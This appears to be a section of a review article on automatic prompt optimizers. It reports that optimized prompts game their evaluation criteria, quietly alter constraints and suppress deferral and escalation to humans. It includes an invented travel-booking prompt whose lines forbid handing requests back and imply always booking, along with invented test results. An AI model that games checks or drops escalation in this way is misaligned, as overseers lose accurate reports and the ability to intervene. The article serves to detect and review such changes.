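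Weakened wording probably didn't cause most of the 27 losses, however. The 200-token cap is a likelier cause, since 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations on HotpotQA came from responses with no readable answer. A single cut-off response could count against several requirements. Three requirements in nine HotpotQA runs would make exactly 27 cases, but the paper doesn't list which cases got worse, so the match may be a coincidence. When the researchers compared only questions with a readable answer under both prompts, abstention violations rose by at most one percentage point.

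The instruction to return only a JSON object is a better example of a rule that stayed in the prompt but was followed less often after optimization. With the cap raised to 1,024 tokens, the model wrote reasoning before the object in 2.7% of responses under the seed prompt, compared with 38.9% under GEPA's prompts, 62.2% under MIPROv2's and 25.7% under TextGrad's. A reviewer who checked only that the format rule was present would have missed this change.

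These findings are compatible with those of Biddulph and Carroll, who looked for new instructions that cause a behaviour, whereas Han and Kim looked for old instructions meant to prevent one. A new line that forbids questions is good evidence that the agent will ask fewer of them, but the survival of an old line that permits them is much weaker evidence that the agent will keep asking.

### Prompts that game their criteria

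A language model can look for the altered wording that a string search misses. In the March 2026 paper on its PrefPO optimizer, Distyl used GPT-4.1 to judge whether optimized prompts gamed their evaluation criteria instead of genuinely satisfying them. The test used 148 writing prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. TextGrad and PrefPO each rewrote every prompt, and GPT-4.1 judged each rewrite by a majority of three votes. It flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts and 37.2% of PrefPO's.

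TextGrad changed a requirement of at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. Another prompt limited the response to 200 words when the original limit was 300. A reviewer can easily read the new limits, but has to compare them with the original prompt to see that they changed, because "exactly 65 sentences" on its own looks like something the user asked for.

The percentages are weak evidence. GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, and Distyl advises caution about the absolute rates. Depending on the method, 83% to 91% of the verdicts were unanimous, but a judge can make the same mistake three times, and no person checked the verdicts. TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO, so GPT-4.1 had more text to find fault with. Distyl also developed one of the two optimizers it compared. The gap is so large that TextGrad probably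 did alter the constraints more freely, but the test did not cover GEPA or MIPROv2, and gaming a sentence count is quite different from weakening a rule about when to ask clarifying questions.

Long prompts are also harder to review. For one task, TextGrad's prompt had 4,002 characters and PrefPO's had 350, and both passed every run. Distyl also tried a version of PrefPO that told the proposer to make only minimal changes. Its prompts averaged 2.2 times the original length, and GPT-4.1 flagged 31% of them. Of the minimal-change prompts, 75.7% passed all 20 test runs, compared with 82.4% for ordinary PrefPO, though the confidence intervals overlap. A developer who plans to review the prompt by hand might accept the lower pass rate.

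### Small edits and large changes in behaviour

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains why readable text does not make behaviour predictable. It compares reward hacking through a model's weights, through selection among its outputs and through its prompts. The paper reports no new experiments with language models, so it is more useful for thinking about the problem than for estimating how often it occurs.

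Wahi distinguishes limits on text from limits on behaviour. A developer can limit how many words an optimizer changes, but a one-line instruction may change the model's behaviour a great deal while a long addition changes little. To limit behaviour, the developer has to measure how far the outputs move. Wahi uses this distance:

```
d = average over requests x of  KL( π_p(· | x) ‖ π_0(· | x) )
```

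Here π_p(· | x) is the distribution of the model's outputs on request x under the new prompt, and π_0(· | x) is the distribution under the seed prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Even by this measure, a prompt could remove nearly all the warranted deferrals and still look very close to the seed, because the measure is an average over all requests. Suppose 2% of requests warrant deferral, and a new prompt cuts the chance that the agent defers on them from 75% to 5% but changes nothing else. If outputs are sorted only into deferrals and non-deferrals, the divergence is about 1.13 on those requests but only about 0.02 on average. By comparison, Wahi cites a limit that works out at 0.19 for the modest step of generating two outputs and keeping the higher-scoring one.

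Wahi describes a production system in which a judge model assessed another model's explanations for the defects it found. Changing the prompt to use the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A reviewer would probably have taken the new vocabulary for a harmless change in style. In another incident, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules, so optimizers can also delete written rules, although this was rare in Han and Kim's runs.

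### Reviewing an invented prompt

The travel agent can show how a review might work in practice. Both prompts below are invented, as are the test results that follow. The developer started with this seed prompt:

```
You book travel for company employees.
If a destination or date is ambiguous, ask before booking.
Decline purchases that the travel policy forbids.
Send fares above the policy limit to the travel manager.
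```

The optimizer returned this prompt, with line numbers added here:

```
1  You are a booking engine. Every request ends in a confirmation number.
2  Compare total prices, including bags, before choosing a flight.
3  If a destination is ambiguous, ask before booking.
4  A destination is ambiguous only if no airport matches its name.
5  Decline purchases that the travel policy forbids.
6  Never hand a request back to the employee.
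7  Example: for "Get me to Portland on Friday morning", book a flight to PDX.
```

The reviewer begins by comparing the seed prompt with the optimized one. The rule about the travel manager is gone, and so are the words "or date". A search for "ask before booking" would have missed the change to the rule about questions, because that phrase is still there. But comparing the text can't reveal the loss of behaviour that the seed never put into words, such as refusals that came from the agent's training. It also misses changes outside the prompt, such as the answer-selection step that AFlow added to its coding workflow.

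Next, the reviewer marks the lines that discourage deferral. Line 6 is obvious, but line 4 takes more thought. Because an airport matches the name "Portland", line 4 means the destination no longer counts as ambiguous, so the agent has no reason to follow line 3. Suppose the reviewer misses lines 1 and 7. Line 1 implies that every request should end in a booking, but it looks like an ordinary description of the agent's role. Line 7 shows the agent guessing instead of asking, which is easy to miss because the line looks like the simple fact that PDX is the airport in Portland, Oregon.

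The reviewer deletes lines 4 and 6 and keeps the useful advice about prices. The reviewer also copies the rule about the travel manager and the words "or date" back from the seed, because the optimizer had removed them.

The edited prompt then needs to be tested on labelled tasks that the optimizer has not used. This test has 200 tasks that warrant deferral and 200 clear ones.

| Prompt | Warranted deferrals | Needless deferrals | Clear tasks solved |
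|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 150 (75%) | 10 (5%) | 150 (75%) |
| Optimized | 30 (15%) | 2 (1%) | 164 (82%) |
| After the first edit | 104 (52%) | 5 (2.5%) | 163 (81.5%) |
| Lines 1 and 7 also deleted | 148 (74%) | 7 (3.5%) | 162 (81%) |

After the first edit, no line explicitly forbids questions, but the agent still makes far fewer warranted deferrals than it did under the seed prompt. The reviewer deletes the remaining new lines one at a time, retests, and finds that lines 1 and 7 are responsible. With both removed, the warranted-deferral rate differs from the seed's by no more than chance would explain, and the agent keeps 12 of the 14 extra clear-task completions gained through optimization. Because the reviewer has now fitted the prompt to these 400 tasks by hand, the final figures should come from new tasks.

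The retest can miss changes too. If only 10 of the 200 deferral tasks involve the travel manager, losing all of those handovers lowers the overall rate by five points, which could be mistaken for chance variation. Reporting refusals, abstentions, questions and handovers separately makes such a loss easier to see, although ten tasks are too few to detect a smaller loss. The test must also use the same model and output limit as the deployed system. Han and Kim's 200-token limit cut off abstentions that no edit to the abstention rule would have restored.
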